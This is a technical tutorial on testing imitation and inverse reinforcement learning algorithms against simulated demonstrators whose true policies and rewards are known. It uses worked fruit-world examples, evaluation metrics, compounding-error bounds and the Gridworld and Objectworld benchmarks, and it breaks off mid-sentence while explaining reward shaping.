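# Evaluating imitation and inverse reinforcement learning with simulated demonstrators whose policies are known

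## How a test with a known demonstrator works

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from records of someone else's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of record to try to infer that person's goals, which is useful well beyond robotics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

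No trip record contains the weight a traveller really puts on a hill, so nobody can look up the right answer. Researchers therefore often begin with a demonstrator they have built themselves. The demonstrator is the agent, human or simulated, whose recorded behaviour an algorithm, called the learner, learns from. When the demonstrator is a program, its maker knows exactly what its goals are and how it chooses actions. This knowledge is the ground truth, which the maker can compare with whatever the learner recovers.

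### A world with an apple and a banana

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is usually a little below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

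*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses an example small enough to work by hand. It has two states, one with an apple and one with a banana, and two actions. Action A leads to the apple with probability 1 − ε and to the banana otherwise, and action B does the reverse. Suppose ε is 0.2, an apple is worth 1, a banana is worth 0, and γ is 0.9.

The return is the total discounted reward over an episode. An agent that gets an apple, then a banana, then an apple collects 1 + 0 + 0.9² = 1.81. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. "Always A" earns 0.8 per round on average, so its expected return over an endless run is 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. The expected return is 2 for "always B" and 5 for choosing by coin toss. For an agent that likes apples, "always A" is therefore the optimal policy, and it requires no memory or randomness.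 Rawat and Rust derive the general result that a fixed function from the current state to an action is enough for optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, put the difference between the two approaches as "how" against "why". Imitation learning, in the narrow sense, wants the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning wants the reward, from which ordinary reinforcement learning can then compute a policy. (Many surveys, theirs included, therefore file the second under the first.)

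Copying a policy and inferring a preference lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the fruit machine so that A now brings bananas. A learner that copied the policy still chooses A, while one that inferred the preference for apples and knows about the rewiring switches to B. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example in which a robot that copies an expert's turns has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can still choose a route.

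Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. A reward of 1 for apples and a reward of 100 for apples both make "always A" the best policy. Every method of inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs an assumption to choose among the candidate rewards.

These tests often use three standard algorithms. Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the average log-probability that the learned policy assigns to the expert's actions. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning scores a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) by a weighted sum of features such as distance or speed, written w · f(τ). In a deterministic world, it assumes that a trajectory's probability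 is proportional to exp(w · f(τ)), and it looks for the weights w that make the demonstrations most likely. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and rewards the learner for actions that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's.

### Running the test

Chan, Bica and colleagues (2021) describe the usual workflow in *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment*, which introduces a hospital simulator with adjustable clinicians. The experimenter picks an environment, a reward and a planner, which is a procedure for turning a reward and a model of the world into a policy. Running the planner produces the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator then acts in the environment while the experimenter records its states and actions. The learner receives this record but not the reward or the policy. The experimenter compares what the learner recovered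 with the truth, then changes one property of the demonstrator and repeats the test.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a patient simulator in which the reward is +1 when every physiological variable is normal and no treatment is active, −1 when at least two variables are abnormal, and 0 otherwise. The planner solves a "soft" version of the optimal-control equations, which adds a bonus for varied choices, and the resulting policy generates the demonstrations.

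A planner that always picked the best action would make a poor stand-in for a person. The common choice is a softmax, or Boltzmann, policy:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the same policy, and the sum runs over all available actions. The inverse temperature β sets how consistently the demonstrator picks the actions it values most. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices become closer to deterministic.

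In the fruit example, the two actions differ in value by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, since the future is the same after either fruit. With β = 5, the demonstrator picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95 percent. A behavioural-cloning learner that sees 10,000 choices recovers this policy by counting how often the demonstrator picks A, which is roughly 95 percent of the time.

An inverse reinforcement learner must also infer the reward behind the choices. It takes the log-odds of A over B, which are about 3, and divides them by the values it assumes for β and the machine. If those assumptions are correct, it gets 3 / (5 × 0.6) = 1, the true value of an apple over a banana. If it wrongly assumes β = 1, it gets 3 / (1 × 0.6) = 5, yet its predictions still match the record perfectly. Only the product of β and the size of the reward affects the choices, so more data from this machine would not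 reveal the error. The error would matter if someone used the estimate to judge whether the demonstrator would give up 2 units of something else for an apple.

This is misspecification, a mismatch between how the demonstrator decides and how the learner assumes it decides. It can cause much worse errors than a wrong scale. Giles and Chan tested it on a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate rewards, where random guessing gives the true reward a probability of 4 percent. Some demonstrators followed a fixed softmax policy, and others were still learning the environment while they demonstrated. When the learner assumed the wrong type, its probability for the true reward was barely above 4 percent even after 181 trajectories. Assuming the right type but getting a detail wrong did far less harm. For one learning demonstrator, the learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent for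 most of the wrong values tested for a parameter of the learning rule.

### Policy, reward and decision process

"Recovering the truth" can therefore mean recovering the policy (95 percent A), the reward (apples are worth 1 more than bananas), or the parameters of the decision process (β = 5). Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others, as the example of the learner with the wrong β shows.

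Some experiments define a demonstrator's reward and demonstration strategy separately. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) simulates users on an eight-by-eight grid, with one set of numbers for a user's reward and a separate number for their strategy. A strategy number near +1 makes the user favor states with high rewards close by, and one near −1 makes them favor states with lower ones. Because the experimenter knows all these numbers, they could tell if a robot confused the reward with the strategy.

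Statisticians call this way of checking a model's parameters "parameter recovery". *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of travel choices, gives a typical example. It generates 100 synthetic datasets from known parameters, then estimates the parameters from the data. The estimates were close to the true values, even for learning rates, which are hard to recover from short sequences of choices. Because the same model generated and fitted the data, a check like this can show that the estimation works, but not that travellers decide the way the model assumes.

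A learner also cannot recover both the demonstrator's reward and its planner from behaviour alone. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explains that maximising a reward produces the same behaviour as minimising its negative. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas and chooses well makes the same choices as someone who prefers bananas and reliably chooses badly. The second explanation sounds absurd, but only an assumption about people rules it out, because the choices fit both. Any learner that claims to recover both the reward and the planner therefore relies on an assumption of this kind.

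### Why recorded human data can't do the same job

An experimenter can hold back part of a record of human behaviour and check how well the learner predicts the missing actions, but the learner with the wrong β would still get a perfect score.

Records of human demonstrators lack the quantities needed for a stricter comparison. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* that direct access to a teacher's policy would require access to the teacher's internal state, which nobody has when the teacher is human. The recorded actions are only samples from the policy, and the reward isn't recorded. Chan and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that finds a tidy decision tree in clinicians' choices. With real records, it is impossible to tell whether the clinicians followed such a tree or the algorithm merely found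 one.

A dataset also holds only what Chan and colleagues call a "single realisation" of each property. The memory, consistency and goals of the clinicians it records are fixed. If an algorithm does badly on their records, nobody can make the same clinicians twice as consistent, keep everything else the same, and see whether the algorithm improves. Comparing two hospitals doesn't solve this, because they differ in many ways at once.

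Much the same problem arises with simpler quantities, such as a robot's average performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that researchers can't tell from real data whether a confidence interval contains the true mean. They can check this with artificial data, over hundreds or thousands of made-up problems. The paper also raises the objection that artificial data may not resemble what a practitioner will meet, and that no one can test every possible distribution. This objection weakens evidence from successes more than evidence from failures. If a learner can't recover a reward in a small, fully known world, with its assumptions satisfied and plenty of data, there is little reason to expect it to work with people.

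### What the experimenter can set

One property of a policy is how much of the history it depends on. Chan and colleagues measure this as the smallest time lag at which the policy behaves as it would with the whole history. A policy is Markov if the current state is enough, and non-Markov otherwise. "Choose A after a banana and B after an apple" is Markov, even though it sounds like it needs memory, because the last fruit is the current state. "Choose A until two apples have come in a row" is non-Markov because it also depends on earlier fruit.

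The experimenter can also choose which information the demonstrator ignores. Clinicians may overlook a test result, and a simulation can reproduce this by deleting some variables before they reach the policy. Chan and colleagues use the fraction of variables that remain as a rough measure of how rational the demonstrator is. The experimenter chooses the demonstrator's reward as well, and it need not be sensible.

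Then there is randomness, where β has to be kept apart from ε. The first belongs to the demonstrator and the second to the machine. A perfectly consistent apple-lover still gets a banana one time in five when ε is 0.2, without having made a single mistake. The two do interact, because a noisier machine shrinks the difference in value between the actions. The softmax formula gives these chances of choosing A:

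| β | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 88% | 50% |

In the last column, the action doesn't affect which fruit the demonstrator gets, so a demonstrator with a fixed softmax policy reveals nothing about its preferences, whatever its β. Giles and Chan found that a demonstrator that is still learning does reveal something in this case, because it tends to repeat actions that happened to be followed by the fruit it prefers and to stop taking actions that weren't.

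Missing information can also make choices look random. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study choices over time usually assume the decision-maker sees things the observer doesn't, so even a fully deterministic policy looks random to the observer. Under a standard assumption about those unseen influences, the choice probabilities again follow the softmax formula. A β estimated from human records may therefore reflect the person's inconsistency, gaps in the record, or both. In a simulation, the experimenter knows which it is because they chose what would make the demonstrator's choices look random.

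What makes it possible to change these properties separately is the way the probability of a trajectory breaks up. In a Markov decision process with a Markov policy, Gammelli and colleagues write it, in slightly different symbols, as

p(τ) = p(s₀) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t) · T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The policy π and the environment T are separate factors, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other. Chan and colleagues keep this separation but let each factor depend on the past, and by different amounts. A demonstrator that uses only recent history can then act in an environment that depends on a longer history, or the other way round. When interpreting the results, this means that behaviour that depends on the past may do so because of the environment rather than the demonstrator. In the original fruit world, the best policy doesn't need to count apples, so a demonstrator that counts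 them does so out of habit. If the machine instead runs out after three apples in a row, even an ideal demonstrator that prefers apples has to count them.

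## Scoring a recovered policy against the true one

Researchers most often score a recovered policy by action matching, which measures how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions on held-out data. Action matching doesn't require running the learner in the environment, and it works on human records as well as simulated ones. But there are several ways to compute it, and they can rank the same two learners differently.

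### Four measures of action matching

Let π* be the demonstrator's true policy and π̂ the learner's. In the i-th of N held-out decisions, the demonstrator saw state s_i and took action a_i. Top-choice accuracy is the share of decisions in which the learner's most probable action is the one the demonstrator took:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i 1[a_i = argmax_a π̂(a | s_i)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

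The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures ranking instead. With two actions, take a random decision in which the demonstrator chose A, in state s, and a random one in which it chose B, in state s′. The AUC is the chance that the learner gave A a higher probability in s than in s′, with ties counting half:

AUC = P[π̂(A | s) > π̂(A | s′)] + ½ P[π̂(A | s) = π̂(A | s′)]

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so a learner can get the probabilities badly wrong and still score well. Suppose the demonstrator picks action A 90 percent of the time in one state and 50 percent of the time in another, and visits both equally often. The true policy and a learner that predicts 60 and 59 percent both have an AUC of 0.74.

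Cross-entropy uses the probabilities themselves. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to each recorded action:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ_i log π̂(a_i | s_i)

Lower is better, and behavioural cloning usually trains by minimising this quantity. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the learner's probabilities with the true ones. If d(s) is the share of decisions that the demonstrator makes in state s, then

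KL = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π*(a | s) log [π*(a | s) / π̂(a | s)]

The KL divergence between the true policy π* and the recovered policy is zero only if the two agree in every state the demonstrator visits. Accuracy, AUC and cross-entropy require only the recorded actions, but the KL divergence requires π*, which is available only when the demonstrator is simulated.

The expected cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which no learner can reduce. A cross-entropy of 0.62 nats is nearly perfect if the entropy is 0.61 nats, but poor if the demonstrator is deterministic, since the entropy is then 0. Recorded actions alone are enough to rank two learners by KL divergence, because the unknown entropy is the same for both, but they don't show how far either learner is from the true policy.

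### Why the true policy can lose on accuracy

Suppose the demonstrator picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, whatever the state. A learner that always chooses A matches 70 percent of the demonstrator's actions. A learner that has recovered the policy exactly, and samples its actions from it, matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. A learner that picks A with probability q has a match rate of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so tuning the learner to maximise its match rate would push it away from the true policy.

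Scoring the learner's top choice instead of a sampled action avoids penalizing a learner for matching the true probabilities, but it discards most of the information about the learner's own probabilities. The true policy chooses A 70 percent of the time, so a learner that gives A a probability of 51 percent and one that gives it 99 percent both score 70 percent. The AUC doesn't help either. The true policy gives A the same probability in every state, so every comparison is a tie and even the true policy scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

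Cross-entropy reverses the order. The exact policy scores 0.61 nats, and a learner that gives A a probability of 99 percent scores 1.39. If a learner gives A a probability of 100 percent, its cross-entropy becomes infinite the first time the demonstrator picks B.

A random demonstrator therefore puts a ceiling on accuracy. The best anyone can do is to name the demonstrator's most likely action in each state, which gives an expected accuracy of Σ_s d(s) max_a π*(a | s). For a softmax demonstrator with two actions whose values differ by 1, the ceiling is 1 / (1 + e^−β):

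| β | Best top-choice accuracy | Match rate when sampling from the true policy | Lowest expected cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.04 |

An accuracy of 73 percent is the best possible if β, the demonstrator's consistency, is 1, but a serious failure if β is 5. The experimenter who built the demonstrator knows β and can tell which it is. With human records, the best possible accuracy is unknown, so a low score may mean that the learner is bad or that the people were inconsistent. Picking an algorithm from tests at a single β is also risky, because Chan and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms changes with β.

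### How a 1 percent error rate can ruin an episode

All of these scores use states that the demonstrator visited. A learner acting on its own will make mistakes, which can lead it to states where it has no examples.

Consider a task of 100 steps that pays 1 for each correct step, in which any mistake is irrecoverable, so that the step with the mistake and all later ones pay nothing. The demonstrator never errs. The learner errs with probability 1 percent at each step, so its held-out accuracy is 99 percent. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The expected number of correct steps is 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^100, or about 63, so it loses about 37 steps on average. (The two 37s agree only because the error rate times the number of steps happens to be 1.)

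A learner with the same accuracy can also lose very little reward. In the fruit world with ε = 0.2, a demonstrator that always picks A collects 80 apples on average in 100 rounds. A learner that picks B by mistake 1 percent of the time collects 0.6 fewer on average, because each mistake lowers the chance of an apple by 0.6 in that round and does not affect later rounds.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the damage can get. Let H be the horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode, and let η be the learner's error rate, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, then

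J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ηH²

where J is the expected return. The reasoning is short. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by any given step is at most ηH. After a mistake, it can lose at most 1 per step, and there are H steps, which gives ηH × H. The result holds for any such reward, and it doesn't require mistakes to be recoverable. Since nobody can lose more than H, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound for a deterministic demonstrator as the smaller of H and ηH², up to a constant factor.

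For the 100-step task, ηH² is 100, so the bound allows a loss of all 100 steps, but the learner actually loses 37. The loss can still grow almost quadratically with the length of the task. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as much. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites another example, due to Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program's error rate is 1 percent when it gets the correct previous item, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected errors over 100 items when it has to rely on its own output.

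*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that with discounting, the worst-case loss is still quadratic, but in the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This horizon is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The guarantee improves if the error rate is measured on the states the learner itself visits. Ross and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most uηH, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. In the fruit world, u is 0.6 and the bound equals the actual loss of 0.6 apples. In the irrecoverable task, u is as large as H, so the bound is quadratic in H again.

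The DAgger algorithm aims for a low error rate on the states the learner reaches. It runs the learner, asks the demonstrator what it would have done in each of those states, adds the answers to the data and retrains. Asking a person thousands of such questions is expensive, but a simulated demonstrator can answer in any state with very little computation. An experimenter can therefore also score the learner by comparing the recovered policy π̂ with the true policy π* along the learner's own path. Held-out human records aren't enough for this test because they contain no actions for states the person never visited.

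### How many demonstrations a long task needs

The quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate as given and doesn't cover how many demonstrations the learner needs to reach it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that even in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound can't be improved, a learner needs only one demonstration to do as well as the demonstrator.

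Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the number of demonstrations n instead. They study behavioural cloning that minimises cross-entropy, which they call log loss. Suppose the learner chooses from a set Π of candidate policies, the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is in Π, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

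J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and R = 100, the loss is at most 0.85. If the episode becomes twice as long and R rises to 200, the bound doubles to 1.7, whereas a bound quadratic in episode length would quadruple. If the total reward stays the same as the episode gets longer, the bound doesn't grow.

The key step in the proof is to use the probability that the learner and the demonstrator disagree at least once in an episode, instead of the probability that they disagree at a single step. With a deterministic demonstrator, this probability is the same in the demonstrator's episodes as in the learner's, because until the first disagreement they take the same actions and so reach the same states with the same probabilities. The loss in an episode with a disagreement is at most R, so the expected loss is at most R times this probability.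 In the irrecoverable task, that is 63 percent of 100, or 63 steps, which is well above the true loss of 37 but below the 100 that the quadratic bound allows.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, since a learner that errs 1 percent of the time still loses 37 steps. Under the newer result's conditions, n demonstrations put the same limit on the chance of a mistake in an episode, whatever its length. If mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, the error rate per step must be lower in a longer task.

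One of those conditions is that the set of candidate policies doesn't grow with the horizon. This is reasonable when the same rule or neural network applies at every step. If the learner has to fit a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H, and the loss is again quadratic in H when the reward at each step can be as high as 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* studies such policies in a world with |S| states and finds that behavioural cloning loses at most on the order of |S|H²/n. Querying the demonstrator doesn't improve this bound in the worst case.

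Most simulated people are random, and for them the guarantee is weaker. Foster and colleagues show that the loss is then at most of the order of

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(n) log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's expected return varies with its own random choices. When the first term dominates, halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations instead of about twice as many. σ² can be as large as R²/4, which happens when a single coin toss decides whether the episode's return is 0 or R. The number of demonstrations needed for a given loss then grows with H² if the reward at every step can be as high as 1. But for the softmax demonstrator in the fruit world with β = 5, σ² is only about 1.6 over 100 rounds, against a maximum of 2,500, because no single choice changes the expected return much.

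They also tested the theory with demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning, on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. After they scaled the reward to remove the effect of episode length, the learner's loss didn't grow with the horizon on either task, and on BeamRider it fell slightly. Their results for text generation were less clear.

### When actions are continuous

If the demonstrator turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees and the learner turns it by 10.001, the learner's action counts as an error under exact-match accuracy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that more data doesn't fix this problem. In their example, n samples of a smooth policy are enough to learn it to within about 1/n, yet the expected exact-match error is still 100 percent. A bound that multiplies this error by H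 or H² is useless. The log-loss guarantee for deterministic demonstrators has the same problem, since it also requires the learner to match the demonstrator's actions exactly most of the time.

The usual replacement is the distance between the two actions, often squared. But a small distance on the demonstrator's states can go with a large loss in use. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the learner's loss, in the worst case, is at least a constant times

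min{1.05^H × ε_n, cap}

where ε_n is an error level that some learner can reach on the demonstrator's states with n demonstrations. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The cap depends on how sharply the learner's policy may bend.

In these tasks, the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the demonstrator's control and under no control. Imitation is still hard because there are two possible systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. The demonstrator's policy for each system keeps that system stable but would make the other unstable. A learner that imitates closely will therefore be unstable in one of them, and its small errors will grow. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation.

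The result applies to any learner that has only the demonstrations and doesn't know the dynamics, including inverse reinforcement learning methods that don't interact with the environment. It also assumes that the learner's policy is smooth and Markov, and that any added noise is the same in every state. This particular construction may not apply to policies that break one of these restrictions, such as those that use action chunking (committing to several actions at a time) or diffusion policies (which generate actions with a model that can represent complicated distributions). Plain behavioural cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But if the environment itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

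In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, behavioural cloning with squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunking improved it further. Sending no control signal gave larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it eventually outperformed every learned policy. The task was constructed as a worst case, and ordinary continuous tasks can be much easier. For example, the walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but the loss didn't grow with the horizon.

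### Same return, different behaviour

An experimenter with a simulator can avoid these bounds by running the learner and measuring its return directly. This takes the environment and the true reward, and the experimenter has both. (Applied to a policy that is optimal for a recovered reward, the same comparison gives the expected value difference.)

But equal returns don't imply equal policies. Suppose a demonstrator in the fruit world tosses a coin before the first round to choose A or B, and then sticks with that action for 100 rounds. The current fruit doesn't reveal which action it chose, so its policy is non-Markov. One learner tosses a new coin every round. Another is a Markov learner that copies how often the demonstrator takes each action after each fruit. After the first round, this means choosing A 80 percent of the time after an apple and 20 percent of the time after a banana. If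 the starting fruit is equally likely to be either, the results are:

| Policy | Average apples | Standard deviation | Chance of A after an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator that sticks with one action | 50 | 30 | 80% |
| Markov learner that copies the frequencies | 50 | 7 | 80% |
| Learner that tosses a coin each round | 50 | 5 | 50% |

Return doesn't distinguish between any of these policies, but comparing how often each state-action pair occurs separates the coin-tosser from the demonstrator. "Apple, then A" makes up 40 percent of the demonstrator's rounds after the first and 25 percent of the coin-tosser's. Adversarial imitation tries to reduce this kind of difference, and has a theoretical advantage over behavioural cloning. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports a worst-case bound for distribution matching that grows with H instead of H², assuming unlimited samples.

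Matching these frequencies at every step guarantees the same expected return under any reward that depends on the state and action, because the expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by the frequencies. But it doesn't guarantee the same risks. The demonstrator usually ends up with about 80 apples or about 20, while the Markov learner that copies its frequencies usually ends up near 50.

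Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore propose comparing whole distributions of returns using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the fruit example, the distance between the demonstrator and the Markov learner is about 24 apples. They prove that even in a three-step task with rewards of at most 1 per step, some demonstrators with memory are at least 0.5 away from every Markov policy. Their main algorithms assume that the demonstrator's reward is known.

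The strictest comparison is between distributions over whole trajectories. The environment's factors are the same in both distributions and cancel, so the trajectory-level KL divergence is the sum of the action-level divergences at each step. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that maximum likelihood with unlimited data minimises this divergence. They treat error in the reward's parameters separately.

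The sum has to use the demonstrator's probabilities given the full history. Even an experimenter who has the true policy can make the mistake of using only the current fruit. The Markov learner's divergence from the sticky demonstrator then comes out as zero, and the learner looks perfect. With the full history, the divergence is about 0.5 nats in every round after the first, or about 50 nats over the episode.

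### Choosing a measure

Gavenski and colleagues complain that imitation learning lacks standard ways of evaluating its results, which makes methods hard to compare. Part of the difficulty is that researchers want to know different things:

| Question | Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the learner guess the next action? | Top-choice accuracy | Recorded actions, plus π* to find the ceiling |
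| Does it know where A is more likely? | AUC | Recorded actions |
| Which learner has better probabilities? | Cross-entropy | Recorded actions |
| How far are its probabilities from the truth? | KL divergence | π* |
| Does it do the task as well? | Return | The environment and the true reward |
| Would it do as well under other rewards? | Distance between state-action distributions | The environment and runs of both policies |
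| Does it take the same risks? | Wasserstein distance between returns | The environment, the true reward and runs of both policies |
| Does it behave the same way over a whole episode? | Trajectory-level KL divergence | π* given the full history |

Return can be very noisy, though it seems the natural measure for anyone who wants to use the learner. Chan and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method on Acrobot, a pendulum swing-up task. The returns varied so much during training that it was unclear which method was better. On simulated hospital data, held-out AUC clearly separated the two. Both the task and the measure changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the measure contributed to the clearer result.

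More episodes reduce the noise, but the number needed depends on the policy. In the fruit world, about 100 episodes are enough to estimate the coin-tosser's average return to within one apple, with roughly 95 percent confidence. Estimating it equally well for the demonstrator that sticks with one action takes about 3,700.

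## Gridworld and Objectworld tests with a known reward

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) contains the oldest tests of reward recovery. Its main example was a five-by-five grid with a reward of 1 in the top-right square and 0 everywhere else. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 percent of the time it moved in a random direction instead. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy. The learning algorithm received the grid's transition probabilities and the whole policy, rather than a sample of trajectories.

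Even so, the policy didn't determine the reward. If the demonstrator is optimal, then its action a* in each state must be worth at least as much as any other:

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

For a given policy, Q is a linear function of the reward, so linear programming can find rewards that satisfy these conditions. Many rewards do, so Ng and Russell favoured those that made the demonstrator's action much better than the second-best one. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. With a suitable penalty, the recovered reward looked much like the true one. But the true reward was zero in 24 of the 25 squares, so the penalty suited this test particularly well.

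They also tried a continuous version, in which the agent moves around a square and the learner estimates the value of each policy from 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps. The best policy for the recovered reward differed from the true optimal policy in about 3 to 10 percent of the square. The two policies' returns under the true reward showed no statistically significant difference.

### Objectworld

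Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced a harder test, Objectworld, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). It is a 32-by-32 grid with objects scattered at random, each with an inner and an outer colour. The reward is +1 in squares within three steps of an object with outer colour 1 and within two steps of one with outer colour 2, −1 in squares that meet only the first condition, and 0 elsewhere. The inner colours don't affect the reward, but the learner isn't told this.

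No weighted sum of "near colour 1" and "near colour 2" can represent this reward. Squares near neither colour are worth 0, so the constant term must be 0. Squares near only colour 2 are also worth 0, so colour 2 must have a weight of 0. Squares near only colour 1 are worth −1, so colour 1 must have a weight of −1. The sum then gives −1 for squares near both, where the true reward is +1.

The demonstrator was a maximum-entropy policy, which usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The main comparison was between three learners: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which used a linear reward; FIRL, which built new features from logical conjunctions of the given ones; and the new method, GPIRL, which used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships between features and reward.

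Levine and colleagues scored the learners by expected value difference, the return lost by acting on the recovered reward r̂ instead of the true reward r:

EVD = J_r(π_r) − J_r(π_r̂)

Here π_r is the optimal policy for r, π_r̂ is the optimal policy for r̂, and J_r is the expected return under the true reward. In the fruit world, where ε is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, a learner that wrongly infers that the demonstrator likes bananas always picks B. Its expected return is 2 instead of 8, so the expected value difference is 6. A learner that estimates an apple's reward as 5 instead of 1 still picks A, so its expected value difference is 0.

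With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards led to policies about as good as those from the true reward. The other two learners improved with more data but still did worse. More data couldn't fix the linear learner's problem, because its reward had the wrong form. Levine and colleagues also tested the recovered rewards in four new random worlds, since a learner can do well in the original world by memorising which squares are good without learning that the colours matter.

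Variants of this score are common. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, define the loss of a policy as

ℓ(π) = Σ_s μ(s) [V*(s) − V^π(s)]

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, V*(s) is the best achievable expected return from there, and V^π(s) is the policy's. They used it for learners that didn't know the dynamics, in games such as blackjack. Their methods beat most of the older ones that did know the dynamics, although FIRL did especially well in a domain with many features.

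Expected value difference requires solving a planning problem for each recovered reward, and the planner may cause a poor score. It also covers only the environments in which the experimenter runs the policy. Comparing the recovered reward directly with the true one would be convenient.

### Why the distance between rewards misleads

Suppose someone chooses once between two options with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. One learner recovers (10, 9), which is a Euclidean distance of about 12 from the true rewards. Another recovers (0.9, 1.0), which is 0.14 away. The first learner still picks the better option, while the second picks the worse one and loses 0.1 in reward.

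The first error is harmless because it only changes the scale. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every policy's return by c, so the best policy stays the best. As the example with the wrong β showed, a learner that doesn't know β can't infer the scale from a softmax demonstrator's choices.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change with the same effect. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, write it as

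R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can assign any number to each state. Over a trajectory, the added terms are

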